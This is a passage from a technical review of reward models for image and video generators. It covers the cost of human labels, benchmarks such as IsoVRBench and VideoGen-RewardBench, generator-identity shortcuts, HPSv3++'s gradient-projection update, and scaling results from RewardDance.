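Without checklists, PickScore did less damage than the Arena reward model according to both judges. With both checklists, the Arena reward model did better according to both, though only slightly according to Gemini. Newer votes may therefore be more useful once other rewards prevent the worst failures, but this reading is tentative because each setting was run only once.

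These results weaken the case that old preference data is obsolete, but PickScore had substantial help from other models. Recent language models generated the checklists, and a 27-billion-parameter VLM answered them. The task also suited PickScore, which only had to rank pictures of the same prompt from one generator. The training pictures were 512 pixels on each side, the same size as those in Pick-a-Pic. Each update also combined many pictures, so many of PickScore's random errors would have canceled out. A reward model can be fairly inaccurate on single pairs and still be useful for training, as long as its errors aren't all in the same direction.

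### What fresh labels can and can't fix

Fresh human labels should help when people notice a fault that is missing from the reward model's training data. Annotators would probably mark down garbled text or excessive texture if they saw images the generator made during training. Even the Arena voters saw only images from finished generators on the leaderboard.

*Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a loop for collecting such labels. The developers trained their generator against the current reward model, had people compare the new pictures, trained a new reward model that accounted for the bad cases, and repeated. They write that this raised the limit on performance, but don't give figures for how much the new labels added.

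McAllister and colleagues trained a generator without a reward model. For about four hours, one of the researchers picked the picture they preferred from each pair made by the current generator, making 3,200 choices over 50 rounds of training. At five cents each, the choices would cost $160. The example pictures improved, but this was a small demonstration that followed one person's taste. The choices also train only that generator, whereas a developer can reuse a reward model.

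Fresh comparisons must also pair the right pictures. If a generator has drifted so far that every picture of a storybook scene looks like a photograph, comparing its pictures with one another won't reveal the drift. Annotators would need to see pictures from the original generator too. Ban and colleagues' photorealism detector uses such pictures for the same reason.

For faults that voters tend to overlook, such as missing objects, a checklist works better than more votes. It includes a question about each object, so a missing object lowers the score even if the picture is beautiful.

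Theory also suggests that extra comparisons bring small returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model and tested it on language models. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the original model. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 11.5 to 13.8, which allows a gain only about 10% larger, and only if K rises too. The calculation assumes that the labels reflect what people really want, apart from random noise.

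Checklists and detectors also have limits. Ban and colleagues did not have people check the questions about prompt content, and their detectors cover only the two faults they had already found. People had to look at pictures from the trained generator to find those faults, but they examined only 205 failures, far fewer than the number of comparisons needed to train a new reward model.

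## Video reward models and their data

A video reward model takes a prompt and a clip and returns one or more scores, usually for how the clip looks, how it moves and how well it matches the prompt. Developers train it much as they train an image reward model, but each label takes more work, so the datasets are smaller. The generators in them also differ widely in quality. On three common benchmarks, knowing only which generator made each clip in a pair is enough to predict people's choice about three times in four.

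### Why video labels cost more

Video pairs take longer to compare than image pairs because annotators have to watch both clips. Annotators took about six and ten seconds to judge the two HPDv3 image pairs with published times. Playing two five-second clips once each takes ten seconds, before the annotator replays an unclear movement or makes a decision.

Most datasets ask for several verdicts because a clip can look sharp and still move badly. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (also known as VideoAlign), Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators judge each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt, and a reviewer settled disagreements. For 182,000 pairs, this comes to 546,000 viewings and 1.6 million verdicts. Playing every pair once for each annotator would take about 1,500 hours at five seconds a clip. At five cents per verdict, the rate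 used earlier for image choices, the labels would cost about $82,000, excluding the reviewers.

*VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls large-scale human feedback "highly costly". Its 20 raters, mostly graduate students, needed about four weeks to score 33,600 clips. Each scored 1,000 to 2,000, only enough for about one rater per clip.

Making the clips is expensive too, because the generator has to produce dozens of frames that fit together. More than half of the VideoScore clips came from an existing collection, which saved the cost of generating them. Post-training raises the cost further. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used 128 H200 processors for each run on a video generator with 5 billion parameters, four times as many as Ban and colleagues used for FLUX.2-dev.

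### The main human-labeled datasets

Two other large datasets come from *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) and *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang et al., 2025), the successor to VideoScore.

| Dataset | Clips | Generators | Labels | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoFeedback, for VideoScore (2024) | 33,600, plus 4,000 real | 11, including Pika, ModelScope and Sora | Scores from 1 to 4 on five aspects | 20 raters |
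| VisionReward (2024) | 30,000, plus 3,000 real | CogVideoX, Open-Sora and VideoCrafter2 | 2 million answers to 64 yes-or-no questions | Trained annotators from a specialist company |
| VideoAlign, for VideoReward (2025) | 108,000 | 12, from Gen-2 to Kling 1.5 | 182,000 pairs, each judged on three aspects | Three professional annotators per pair |
| VideoFeedback2, for VideoScore2 (2025) | 27,168 | More than 20, from ModelScope to Kling 1.6 | Scores from 1 to 5 and comments on three aspects | 15 annotators |

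VideoReward, the reward model from VideoAlign, learns from pairs and allows for ties. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with a constant θ, which Liu and colleagues set to 5:

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ e^r(B)).

When two clips have equal scores, each has a one-in-six chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is two thirds. The same annotators also rated each clip from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could compare pairwise labels with ratings. On their benchmark, a model trained on pairs reached 72.6% accuracy and one trained on ratings reached 70.2%. The pairwise model probably did better because annotators can often see a difference between two clips even when they would rate both 4.

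VideoReward also separates its scores. Its backbone processes the video first and computes the scores for visual quality and motion before it processes the prompt. This prevents a change in the prompt from changing a clip's visual score, which can happen in an ordinary design.

VisionReward breaks the judgment down much further, into 64 questions that a VLM answers about each clip. The score is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights with only 1,795 human comparisons, but they had first trained the VLM on 2 million human answers. Annotators agreed on 89.3% of the video answers. Most image datasets report lower agreement on overall preference, but narrow questions are easier to agree on.

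Claude Sonnet 4 helped label the videos in VideoFeedback2. Annotators wrote short comments such as "low resolution", and the model expanded them into full explanations and gave its own scores without access to the human ones. He and colleagues averaged the two scores when they differed by two points, which happened for 14% of the scores in a sample of 4,951 videos.

*Through the PRISM* (2026) has 26,391 training pairs from open generators, each judged by three professional annotators. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) keeps 84,597 pairs after dropping those with low agreement, and its ten generators include Kling 3.0. *FIRM-Video* (2026) includes clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3, but about nine tenths of its roughly 30,000 samples come from VideoFeedback2. The popular leaderboard Video Arena covers more generators but doesn't release its votes, according to *TasteRoute* (2026).

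### Old clips and new ones

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier datasets no longer reflect what people want, because they contain short, low-resolution clips full of obvious faults. Most VideoFeedback clips last one to three seconds, while those in VideoAlign last three to six. A reward model trained on the older clips may miss fine detail and slow changes, and may over-penalize flicker that newer generators have mostly eliminated.

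Liu and colleagues tested reward models on two benchmarks. The video part of GenAI-Bench has clips of about two seconds, mostly from older generators. VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues labeled themselves, has clips of four to six seconds from 12 newer generators. Li and colleagues later tested the same reward models, and the table shows both groups' results, excluding ties.

| Reward model | GenAI-Bench, Liu | VideoGen-RewardBench, Liu | GenAI-Bench, Li | VideoGen-RewardBench, Li |
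|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| PickScore | – | – | 74.1% | 62.6% |

VideoScore fell to chance on the newer clips in the first group's test but lost only nine points in the second group's. VideoReward's lead over it on those clips is therefore 23 or 12 points, depending on who ran the test. Even the smaller figure overstates the effect of changing generators, because the two models have different backbones and VideoReward was trained on labels that the benchmark's makers collected.

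PickScore, which scores frames one at a time and was trained only on still images, did better on the old clips than any of the video models in the table. Xu and colleagues also found that PickScore beat VisionReward on GenAI-Bench, by 75.4% to 74.4%, but on their own test set of six-second clips, PickScore scored 61.6% and VisionReward 72.1%. They conclude that longer clips contain motion that a frame-by-frame score misses. That is plausible, but their six-second clips came from the same three generators as VisionReward's training data, which gave VisionReward an advantage.

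Newer training clips don't guarantee a better reward model either. VideoScore2 was trained on more recent clips than VideoReward, but He and colleagues found that it scored lower on VideoGen-RewardBench, with 51.5% against VideoReward's 59.7%, this time counting ties.

### Changing one property at a time

Clips from two generators differ in looks, motion and content at once, so a reward model can't learn from a preference label which difference mattered. Li and colleagues instead take a clip from the open generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B and make a second version that is worse in a chosen way. The original, called the anchor, is always the preferred side.

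To make a shuffled clip, software cuts the anchor into six segments and reorders them so that none stays in its original position. Both clips contain the same frames, so a model can distinguish them only by frame order. IsoVRBench contains 1,000 pairs for each of eight such interventions. The table gives the share of pairs on which people, and the best of nine reward models, preferred the anchor.

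| Intervention | How the second clip differs | People | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments in the wrong order | 100% | 60.8% |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames, each held until the next, so motion stutters | 93% | 71.6% |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between fixed frames of the anchor | 100% | 84.7% |
| Attribute Edit | Made from a prompt with one attribute changed or removed | 98% | 78.9% |
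| Reduced Steps | Made with 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 84% | 80.5% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | A smaller generator continues from the anchor's first frame | 98% | 76.3% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | Made by a generator with 5 billion parameters | 98% | 89.6% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Made by a generator with 1.3 billion parameters | 100% | 81.6% |

People are needed only to confirm that each kind of change is visible. Raters judged 45 pairs per intervention and agreed with the intended answer on 347 of 360. They also saw 64 pairs of identical clips and called every one a tie. Reduced Steps had the lowest agreement, so some of its labels are probably wrong or describe differences too small to see.

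Li and colleagues also checked whether Motion Re-gen changes only the motion. Raters shown single frames from 45 pairs found no difference in 41, and the other four split three to one. But when raters judged the *visual quality* of whole clips, they preferred the anchor in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. Bad motion evidently made the picture seem worse. The separate judgments of visual quality and motion in datasets such as VideoAlign probably overlap in the same way, however clear the instructions are.

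### Most reward models miss frame order

Of the nine reward models tested on IsoVRBench, VideoReward had the highest average, 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. It also did best on shuffled clips, with 60.8%. Six of the models scored below 50% on those clips, partly because Li and colleagues count ties as wrong, but four were still below 50% when ties were excluded.

One possible reason is that reward models process only a few frames. VideoReward normally uses ten from a five-second clip, fewer than two per segment. When Li and colleagues gave it more frames, its accuracy on shuffled clips rose to 66.1%, the highest of any model at any frame count. The average gain across all 11 models they tested was just 1.5 points. Extra frames helped more with stuttering, where VideoReward's accuracy reached 82.3%.

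The other two models were general VLMs prompted as judges. GPT-4.1 got 58.9% on shuffled clips and Qwen3-VL-8B got 57.1%. Both date from 2025 and scored each clip separately, using eight frames, so newer VLMs given both clips together might do much better.

The cause seems to be the training data. VideoReward's backbone, Qwen2-VL-2B, can learn frame order: it reached 84.9% on new shuffled clips after training on constructed pairs. Ordinary human comparisons provide little training signal for this because generators rarely produce two clips that differ only in the order of events.

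Common benchmarks don't reveal this weakness. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in the same order as the Weak Gen (5B) pairs, but that ranking is almost unrelated to the models' accuracy on shuffled clips.

### What the generators' names predict

Li and colleagues measured how well generator identity alone could predict the labels in existing benchmarks. For each pair of videos, their predictor picks the one from the generator that won more often against the other generator in the rest of the data. It does not use the videos' content.

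| Benchmark | Generators | Names alone | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0, 2,494 pairs | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% |

Generator names predict preferences so well because the generators' win rates differ widely. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 only 16.8%. A reward model could therefore score high on these benchmarks by recognizing the generator, but a high score doesn't show that it did, since a perfect judge would also usually favor Kling.

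To see whether VideoReward does rely on identity, Li and colleagues compared its scores with people's choices for the four generators in VBench-2.0.

| Generator | Comparisons won, people | Comparisons won, VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| Kling | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| Sora | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| CogVideo | 28.1% | 40.9% |

They report that VideoReward overrates the two generators they say it was trained on, Kling and CogVideo, and underrates the other two. They put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at one in eight. Their explanation also mistakes VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues built for testing, for VideoReward's training data. Liu and colleagues don't list CogVideo among the 12 training generators, so VideoReward can't have learned how to rate CogVideo from its training data.

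A simpler explanation consistent with the numbers is a domain gap, meaning that VideoReward struggles to tell unfamiliar generators apart. Win rates for Sora, HunyuanVideo and CogVideo span 34 points when people judge the videos, but only seven when VideoReward does. Three generators are too few to be sure.

Dataset builders can make the shortcut less useful. *VideoScore* converted all its clips to the same frame rate and cropped out Pika's watermark. *VA-Judger* (2026), which covers video with sound, includes pairs in which both clips come from the same generator and prompt but different random seeds.

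### Training without human labels

Li and colleagues also trained two reward models on 160,000 constructed pairs, 20,000 for each intervention. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the plain Qwen2-VL-2B backbone and used no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward, so its training combined human preference labels with the constructed pairs. Both models have the same size and design as VideoReward. The table shows the accuracy of all three on human choices, excluding ties.

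| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, human labels | 73.2% | 69.9% | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| IsoVRM-Q2, constructed pairs | 71.5% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| IsoVRM-VR, both | 73.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-Q2 beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0 and came within about two points of it on the first two benchmarks, a strong result for a model trained without human preferences. The MJ-Bench-Video figures are weak evidence because the test has only 116 pairs, and IsoVRM-VR judged just three more of them correctly than VideoReward did.

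Some of the gain could come from recognizing strong generators, because three of the eight interventions pair a stronger generator with a weaker one. When Li and colleagues left those three out, IsoVRM-Q2 lost between 0.5 and 1.9 points on the benchmarks other than VBench-2.0, so most of its gain on them came from pairs in which one generator made both videos. They don't report this result for VBench-2.0, where it would matter most. IsoVRM-VR ranks that benchmark's four generators in the same order as people do but exaggerates the differences. CogVideo wins 9.7% of its comparisons when the model judges them and 28.1% when people do.

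Constructing the pairs shifts much of the cost from annotators to computing, since the training and validation sets contain 234,075 clips, more than twice as many as VideoAlign. A developer can then rerun the same procedure on a new generator's clips without hiring annotators.

### Generators trained on the constructed rewards

Li and colleagues then post-trained the same generator, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, against each reward model. Raters compared the results on 80 prompts in three rounds. The generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 won 55.4% of its comparisons, the IsoVRM-VR version 51.2% and the VideoReward version 43.3%.

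In head-to-head comparisons, the IsoVRM-Q2 version beat the VideoReward version 56.2% of the time, and the IsoVRM-VR version beat it 57.1%. The test used only 80 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of six to eleven points, depending on how much the repeated verdicts overlap. Different rounds agreed on only 59% of comparisons. The constructed pairs probably did at least as well as the human labels, but the test is too small to show that they did better.

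VBench-2.0 also has an automatic test for generators, with 18 categories. The original generator averaged 47.3, the VideoReward version 49.0, the IsoVRM-Q2 version 49.8 and the IsoVRM-VR version 51.5. The IsoVRM versions' lead over the VideoReward version comes mostly from consistency between camera angles, where both scored about 70 and the VideoReward version scored 33. Without that category, IsoVRM-VR leads VideoReward by about half a point, and IsoVRM-Q2 trails it by more than a point.

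All three versions got worse at mechanics, with scores falling from 64.4 to between 52 and 55. They also got worse at showing actions in the order the prompt requests. The IsoVRM-VR version's score for this dropped from 19.9 to 13.8, even though its reward model was the best at spotting shuffled clips.

### Faults that interventions can't represent

Training on shuffled clips teaches a reward model to detect the visible jumps where segments meet, but not necessarily to check the order of events against the prompt. Given "she sits down, then opens the book", a generator may produce a smooth clip in which she opens the book before sitting down. Swapping two actions in the prompt could cover this case, provided the generator follows the prompt well enough to get the anchor right.

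Faults in the anchor video itself are harder to deal with. If Wan2.2 makes a dropped glass bounce like rubber, the shuffled and stuttering versions contain the same bounce, so comparing them with the anchor doesn't identify it as a fault. The reward model may even learn to tolerate the bounce, because the anchor is always preferred. A newer generator could supply better anchors, but any fault shared by every available generator would still appear in both videos of a pair.

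Interventions also can't provide labels for matters of taste, such as whether moody lighting suits a scene better than bright daylight, or whether a beautiful clip with a missing object is better than a dull one that follows the prompt. Those labels have to come from people or from a model that has learned their preferences.

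## Updating a reward model with fewer new human labels

A developer whose reward model works for older generators can update it with comparisons of newer images instead of collecting a million comparisons again. HPSv3++, released in June 2026, updates HPSv3 with 212,000 new comparisons, less than a fifth of the 1.17 million that Ma and colleagues collected for HPDv3. Accuracy improves on both older and newer images, but the new labels all cover one generator, and HPSv3 helped choose the test pairs. Other groups have tried to build reward models that transfer better from the start, using richer pretrained features or written criteria.

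### Six pictures from one generator

The new dataset, HPDv3++, has about 185,000 prompts, roughly 69% in English and 31% in Chinese. The prompts are drawn from captions of real images, with extra prompts about sports and other activities and prompts for images containing written text. Qwen-Image, a strong generator absent from HPDv3, made six images for each prompt.

Annotators picked the best and worst of the six pictures, once for how well the pictures followed the prompt and once for aesthetics, which here included anatomy, physical plausibility and visible artifacts. Each best-worst pair formed one comparison. If all six seemed equally good on one criterion, the team dropped the group for that criterion.

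Picking the best and worst of six pictures settles nine pairwise comparisons, five involving the best picture and four more involving the worst. The team kept only the pair with the widest gap, which makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test set easier than choosing between two ordinary rollouts.

If annotators judged every prompt on both points, they made about 370,000 choices, which would cost $18,500 at five cents each. Looking at six pictures takes longer than looking at two, so 15 cents may be more realistic, for a total of $55,500. That is far below the estimate of at least $293,000 for HPDv3's new annotations, but slightly above the estimate for all of Pick-a-Pic.

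Comparing pictures from one generator suits reinforcement learning, which also compares rollouts from a single generator. It also prevents the reward model from learning to score pictures by recognizing which generator made them. The team also argues that pairs from generators of very different quality may encourage reward hacking. But a fault present in all six pictures never affects which one is preferred.

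### The old model as a filter

The annotators' choices produced 309,000 pairs, 164,000 for aesthetics and 145,000 for text-following. Cleaning reduced these to 117,000 and 95,000. The team removed noisy prompts and duplicates, then discarded any remaining pair if both HPSv3 and the general VLM Qwen3-VL-32B disagreed with the human label.

This check removes some labeling mistakes, but it also removes pairs on which the annotators were right and both models were wrong. Those pairs would have been especially useful for correcting HPSv3.

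The test pairs went through the same filter, which inflates HPSv3's accuracy on them. It scores 74.5% on aesthetics and 73.3% on text-following. In the extreme case where this check accounted for all the discarded pairs, HPSv3 would have been right on only 53% of the original aesthetic pairs:

0.745 × 117,000 / 164,000 = 0.53.

The same calculation gives 48% for text-following. HPSv3's accuracy on unfiltered pairs probably lies somewhere between these figures and the reported ones.

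### Protecting old knowledge with gradient projection

The team started from a version of HPSv3 with a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained it on the new pairs. Training on new data alone can make a network forget, because each update changes weights that its old predictions depend on. The team used gradient projection to limit forgetting.

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each training step computes one gradient from a batch of new pairs, g_new, and another from a batch of HPDv3 pairs, g_ref. If their dot product is positive, an update that helps with the new pairs also helps with the old ones, and training uses g_new unchanged. Otherwise it uses

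g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref,

which removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old one.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_new = (−3, 1) and g_ref = (1, 1). The dot product is −2 and ‖g_ref‖² is 2, so g_proj = (−3, 1) + (1, 1) = (−2, 2). An update subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, here 0.1.

| Update | Change in weights | Change in loss, new pairs | Change in loss, old pairs |
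|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | (0.3, −0.1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| With projection | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.8 | 0 |

The projected update keeps 80% of the improvement on new pairs without reducing performance on the old ones. This calculation is exact only for very small steps, and each reference batch contains only a few of the 285,000 HPDv3 pairs that the team used, so performance on the old pairs can still drop. The method requires the old data as well as the old model. The computing is inexpensive, since this stage took about two hours on eight H200 processors.

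The team measured accuracy after each stage.

| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++ aesthetics | HPDv3++ text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original backbone | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, newer backbone | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After stage 1, gradient projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After stage 2, unlabeled rollouts | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

With the newer backbone, stage 1 raised accuracy on the new pairs by 7.5 and 12.4 points and lowered it on HPDv3 by 1.1 points. Some of the 12.4-point gain probably came from learning to judge text-following separately, since HPSv3 was trained on overall preferences. The results also don't isolate the effect of projection, because the team didn't compare it with ordinary training on the new pairs or on a mix of old and new pairs.

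Stage 1 scored only 0.2 points higher than the original HPSv3 on aesthetics. The original also beat the version with a newer backbone by six to seven points on the new pairs, although the two were about equally accurate on HPDv3. This may be partly because the original HPSv3 helped decide which test pairs to keep.

### Score spread as a sign of familiarity

Stage 2 adds unlabeled pictures, based on the idea that a reward model's scores vary more on familiar kinds of pictures. The team measured the standard deviation of scores within groups of pictures made from the same prompt, using 500 groups from each of two generators. Stage 1 raised this spread from 2.79 to 5.63 on Qwen-Image, whose pictures were new to HPSv3, but only from 3.53 to 3.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose pictures were already familiar.

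The Bradley–Terry loss would produce this pattern, because training on Qwen-Image pairs pushes the scores of Qwen-Image pictures apart. A narrow spread is harder to interpret, because the pictures may be unfamiliar to the reward model or may just be alike. Two generators are also too few to establish a general rule.

For stage 2, the team had Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Qwen-Image each make pictures for 11,914 prompts. It also took rollouts for 3,000 other prompts from six points in reinforcement learning runs, half on SDXL and half on FLUX.1-dev. Together these supplied 53,742 unlabeled groups. Training on them added three main terms to the loss:

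- a term that favors a wide spread of scores within each group
- a ranking term that compares pictures from different generators
- a term that favors a larger increase in spread for stronger generators and later training steps

The team kept the labeled aesthetic pairs in the mix so that the scores would stay tied to human choices.

The reward model also receives two extra inputs. A developer supplies the current training step, scaled from 0 to 1. A small network, the capability encoder, estimates how strong the generator is; according to the HPSv3++ model card, it infers this from the pictures. The two inputs adjust the numbers inside the score head:

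new value = multiplier(capability, step) × old value + offset(capability, step).

The same picture can therefore get different scores early and late in a training run.

### Better judgment or larger numbers

A wider spread of scores doesn't by itself mean better judgment. Doubling every score doubles the spread but leaves the order unchanged, so preference accuracy stays the same. Doubling also has no effect on reinforcement learning methods that subtract a group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 2, 4 and 6.

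In one test, HPSv3++ kept the pictures fixed and changed only the training-step input from 0 to 1, so the reward model received no new information about picture quality. The average spread still rose from 0.72 to 1.05 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.99 to 1.21 on Qwen-Image. The model had also been trained to widen the spread. The loss set a target at the last step of 1.4 times the stage 1 value, and the measured ratio for SDXL and Qwen-Image was about 1.4.

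Another experiment trained the stage 1 model only to widen or narrow the spread of its scores on unlabeled pictures. Widening left accuracy on HPDv3 at about 77.5% over 3,000 steps, while narrowing lowered it from 77.3% to 75.5%. The loss is unsurprising, because pushing all scores together erases differences the model had learned.

The same doubt applies to the spread of scores during reinforcement learning, which narrowed for HPSv3 but widened from 1.23 to 2.67 for HPSv3++. The team presents the wider spread as a stronger ability to distinguish quality, but the training-step input accounts for part of the increase.

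Most of the jump on HPDv3 from 76.5% to 86.7% must therefore come from something other than the spread, possibly the ranking term. That term compares only pictures from different generators, presumably with the stronger generator's picture as the winner. Most HPDv3 pairs also compare different generators, so the model could score higher there by recognizing strong generators. The same-generator labels rule out this shortcut.

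Results on other datasets fit this explanation. On GenAI-Bench, which compares many generators, accuracy rose from HPSv3's 70.8% to 76.3%. It fell slightly on two test sets with a narrower range of generators, from 66.8% to 66.0% on the ImageReward test set and from 72.2% to 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic.

Stage 2 also raised accuracy on the Qwen-Image pairs, by 4.4 points on aesthetics and 8.3 on text-following, so generator recognition can't be the whole explanation. The text-following gain is surprising because the labeled pairs in stage 2 covered only aesthetics. Both sets of labels describe the same groups of six pictures, so a text-following test pair could also have been an aesthetic training pair unless the team kept the training and test prompts separate.

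The capability encoder may also do more than estimate capability. When the team pretrained it to identify the source generator and then froze it, accuracy on HPDv3 was 77.8%, compared with the full 86.7% when they trained it from scratch during stage 2. Most of the backbone was frozen in stage 2, so the encoder may have helped mainly by giving the model extra weights for judging pictures.

### Is one new generator enough?

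The team used HPSv3 and HPSv3++ to post-train three generators for 500 steps each. The table shows results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures show the requested objects in the requested numbers, colors and positions.

| Generator | Before training | Trained with HPSv3 | Trained with HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.831 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.903 |
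| Qwen-Image | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.968 |

HPSv3++ improved FLUX.1-dev, which HPSv3 had made worse. SDXL still got worse with HPSv3++, but less than with HPSv3. On Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ led HPSv3 by 0.976 to 0.964 at step 300, but the lead had disappeared by the end.

Twelve raters also compared pictures from the two trained versions of Qwen-Image for 100 prompts, and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. Even if all 12 verdicts on a prompt count as one observation, the margin of error is only about eight points, so the preference is clear. But the raters didn't compare either version with the original Qwen-Image, so the study doesn't measure how much training improved the model. The team also used aggressive training settings and found the visual differences less obvious with gentler ones.

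A benefit is easiest to show on Qwen-Image, because all the new human labels were for its pictures. FLUX.1-dev had no new human labels, so its result suggests that the update can help other generators too. However, HPDv3 already contained pictures from FLUX.1-dev, and stage 2 included rollouts from both FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, so none of the three generators was new to the updated model.

The team acknowledges that one generator may not cover the variety of modern output. A stronger test would be to post-train a generator that was released after Qwen-Image and not used in either stage, then have people compare the results.

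### Richer pretrained features

Starting with a backbone that is already good at interpreting images also reduces the number of new labels needed, but ordinary preference training can damage that ability. Su and colleagues gave reward models an image and two captions, one of which was wrong about an object, a position or a number. HPSv3 chose the correct caption 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM without preference training.

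Su and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, but HPSv3 uses the older Qwen2-VL, so the difference between versions may account for some of the gap. Their own experiments on a smaller Qwen3 model support the main claim, since preference training reduced the model's visual understanding. Training fewer of its weights helped only slightly, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones didn't help.

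They had more success with different data, combining 119,765 existing human comparisons from ImageReward's dataset with 37,444 caption pairs, each with one correct and one wrong caption for the same picture. The caption pairs came from existing datasets for teaching visual reasoning, so no new labels were needed. The resulting model, with about 2 billion parameters, scored 66.3% on ImageReward's test set, close to HPSv3's 66.8%. It also did better than HPSv3 at selecting pictures that matched difficult prompts. When it chose among 50 pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, accuracy on GenEval was 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model.

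*DiT-Reward* takes its features from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This doesn't save any human labels, because the reward model trains on the same mix of about 1.5 million comparisons as HPSv3. DiT-Reward scores 77.6% on HPDv3, against 76.9% for HPSv3. All four of its accuracy tests use datasets that also supplied training pairs, so they don't measure how well it transfers to pictures outside its training data.

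Another result suggests that a developer might be able to update such a model more cheaply by retraining only its small score head when new labels arrive. With the generator's weights frozen and only the head trained, accuracy on HPDv3 was still 72.3%. But the head was trained on the full set of comparisons, so it is unclear how few labels would be enough.

The team also used *DiT-Reward* and HPSv3 to post-train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and had two VLM judges score the pictures from 1 to 10.

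| Judge | Original generator | HPSv3, average over training | *DiT-Reward*, average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

Training with *DiT-Reward* made the generator's pictures more realistic and detailed, but they matched the prompt slightly less well late in training. Both runs eventually showed reward hacking. The reward model and the generator began as the same network, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to other generators. *DiT-Reward* would also lose its speed advantage with a generator that uses a different compressed image format, because scoring a picture from its pixels takes 154 milliseconds instead of 54.

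### Larger models that answer yes or no

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) drops the separate score head. It gives a VLM a new picture, a reference picture, the prompt and a list of criteria, and asks whether the new picture is better. The reward is the probability that the model's next word is "yes". The VLM was pretrained to predict the next word, so this format should make better use of what it has already learned.

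*RewardDance* trained versions of its reward model with 1 to 26 billion parameters on preference pairs, along with written explanations from a stronger VLM. It doesn't report the number of human comparisons, so it can't show whether the method needs fewer labels. The table shows accuracy on 2,500 pairs held out from the paper's own data and on more than 4,000 pairs from ImageReward and HPD v1. The last two columns give human scores for how well FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0 followed prompts after training. Before training, FLUX.1-dev scored 67.0 and Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1.

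| Reward model size | Own held-out pairs | Outside pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Accuracy on outside pairs tracks the generators' results better than accuracy on held-out pairs does, and Wu and colleagues recommend it as the more useful measure. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five models. The outside pairs also contain older pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion, so they test transfer to older generators rather than newer ones.

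Changing the reward model's format contributed much less than increasing its size. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, replacing the score head with a "yes" probability raised FLUX.1-dev's result from 70.8 to 71.6, and adding the reference picture raised it to 73.0. On Seedream 3.0, the two changes together added 0.9 points, while going from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 9.9.

Wu and colleagues also treat widely varying rewards late in training as a sign that the generator still produces varied pictures and hasn't learned to exploit the reward model. Rewards varied more with the 26-billion-parameter reward model than with the small ones but, as with HPSv3++, this could partly reflect how each model scales its scores. Scoring the same pictures with every reward model would help show how much of the difference comes from scaling.

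### Written criteria

In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected people's choices and the reasons for them. For each pair of pictures, one annotator proposed five criteria suited to the prompt, such as the realism of the rust on a metal tool. Others revised the list until three in a row accepted it. Annotators then compared the pictures on each criterion and overall, and the researchers kept a label only if more than 70% of annotators agreed.

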